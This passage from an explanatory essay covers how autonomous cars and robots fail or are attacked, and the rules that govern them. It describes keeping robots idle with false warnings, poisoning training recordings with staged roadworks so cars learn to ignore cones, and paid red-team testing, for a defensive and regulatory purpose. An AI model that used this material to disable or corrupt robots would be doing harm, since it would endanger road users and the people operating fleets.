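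A car that moves after a crash can do serious further harm. The Cruise car that hit a pedestrian in 2023 stopped at first, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet. When a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica, it stopped in its lane. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child had minor injuries and had already walked to the side of the road.

A fallback also has to work when the main software does not. In 2021, a Pony.AI test car hit a road divider and a sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly cites federal findings that a diagnostic check could flag a harmless rounding error as a wrong position, so a false alarm had shut down a system that was probably working.

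When a robot is under attack, how quickly it can restart matters as much as where it stops. If shouting a false warning takes five seconds and each robot needs ten minutes to restart, one person can keep up to 120 robots idle, provided he can reach them all. If restarting takes 30 seconds, he can keep only six idle.

### Learning from a fleet's failures

Each failure can provide data for improving the whole fleet. Weave, whose robots fold laundry in San Francisco, contributed its recordings to help train π0.6. According to Physical Intelligence, this reduced repeated missed grasps by 42 per cent and human interventions per load by 50 per cent. Ultra also uses its staff's corrections as training data, much as 1X plans to do with NEO's operators. Agia's thesis adds a way to trace failures to the demonstrations that influenced them most, which helps engineers decide which ones to remove.

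A correction may be incomplete even when a robot has no opponent, as Koopman points out about Waymo's school bus recall in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. In the January incident in Austin, the car had stopped correctly and a person made the error, so a software update may also not be enough.

Attackers can also learn between updates. If they find a new trick every 60 days and each correction takes 20 days to reach the fleet, they have a working trick a third of the time. If they share their methods and find a new one every 20 days, they always have one. The company can reduce that time only by making tricks harder to find or by correcting them faster.

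Attackers might also corrupt the recordings that engineers use to train robots. If people staged enough false roadworks, a company might train its cars to ignore cones, and the cars could then drive into real roadworks. Engineers therefore need to check which recordings are genuine before using them. A taxi company has video of most attacks, but an army may recover nothing from a drone that misses its target.

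### Paying people to make the robot fail

A company can hire people to attack its robots and look for weaknesses before its opponents do. The Marines who reached DARPA's sensor found such weaknesses in a single day. As with Ace, a serious test requires time and a reward for success. The testers also need permission to do anything a real attacker could, as long as it doesn't endanger people. That includes attacking the remote staff and the restart procedure, since the weakness may lie there.

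The rule of three gives a rough upper limit on the chance that an attack will succeed when every attempt so far has failed. Suppose ten testers spend 30 days each without finding a reliable way to stop a delivery robot. If the chance of success is the same every day, we can be 95 per cent confident that people with their skill would succeed less than once per 100 days of trying, on average. But if 1,000 equally skilled people each try for a day after the launch, up to about ten of them could still be expected to succeed.

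Such a test is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving that there are none. Its results also become outdated, because a software update can add new weaknesses and attackers get better tools. Companies rarely publish detailed results from such tests, partly because the details would help attackers.

### What current rules demand

The main road-safety standards deal mostly with accidental hazards rather than attacks. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a car works as designed but the design is inadequate, for example when its software mistakes floodwater for road. Engineers following it look for unknown hazardous situations and try to make them rare. The standard includes foreseeable misuse but leaves out cyberattacks and deliberate abuse. UL 4600 calls for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. It sets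 no maximum crash rate, so the outcome depends a lot on who reviews the argument.

California made a safety case compulsory in April 2026. Companies must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before deploying an ordinary driverless car, or 500,000 at each stage for a heavy lorry (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles. That limit is about 15 times the human rate in the IIHS comparison, so most of the evidence that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

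The DMV can now restrict a company's fleet size or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. Previously, its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a permit. Police can also report a driverless car's traffic violations to its manufacturer, although the rules specify no penalty for those violations.

California's rules are lighter for remote assistants than for remote drivers. Both need training and a driving licence, which can be foreign. But only remote drivers need a permit, because the DMV dropped a proposal to require one for assistants, as Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

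Companies must now report each "immobilization", including how long it lasted, whether the car was on rail tracks, and whether several cars stopped together. This will fill some gaps in the public record, but the definition covers only cars that somebody has to retrieve or drive away. A car that an attacker traps for ten minutes would not count if it then drives off by itself. Many of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer during the San Francisco power cut would not count either, because the cars eventually finished their trips.

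The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), calls for realistic testing to show that weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. It doesn't specify how many attempts testers must make or how much they may know about the weapon, so two weapons could pass after very different tests. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text seems to be public.
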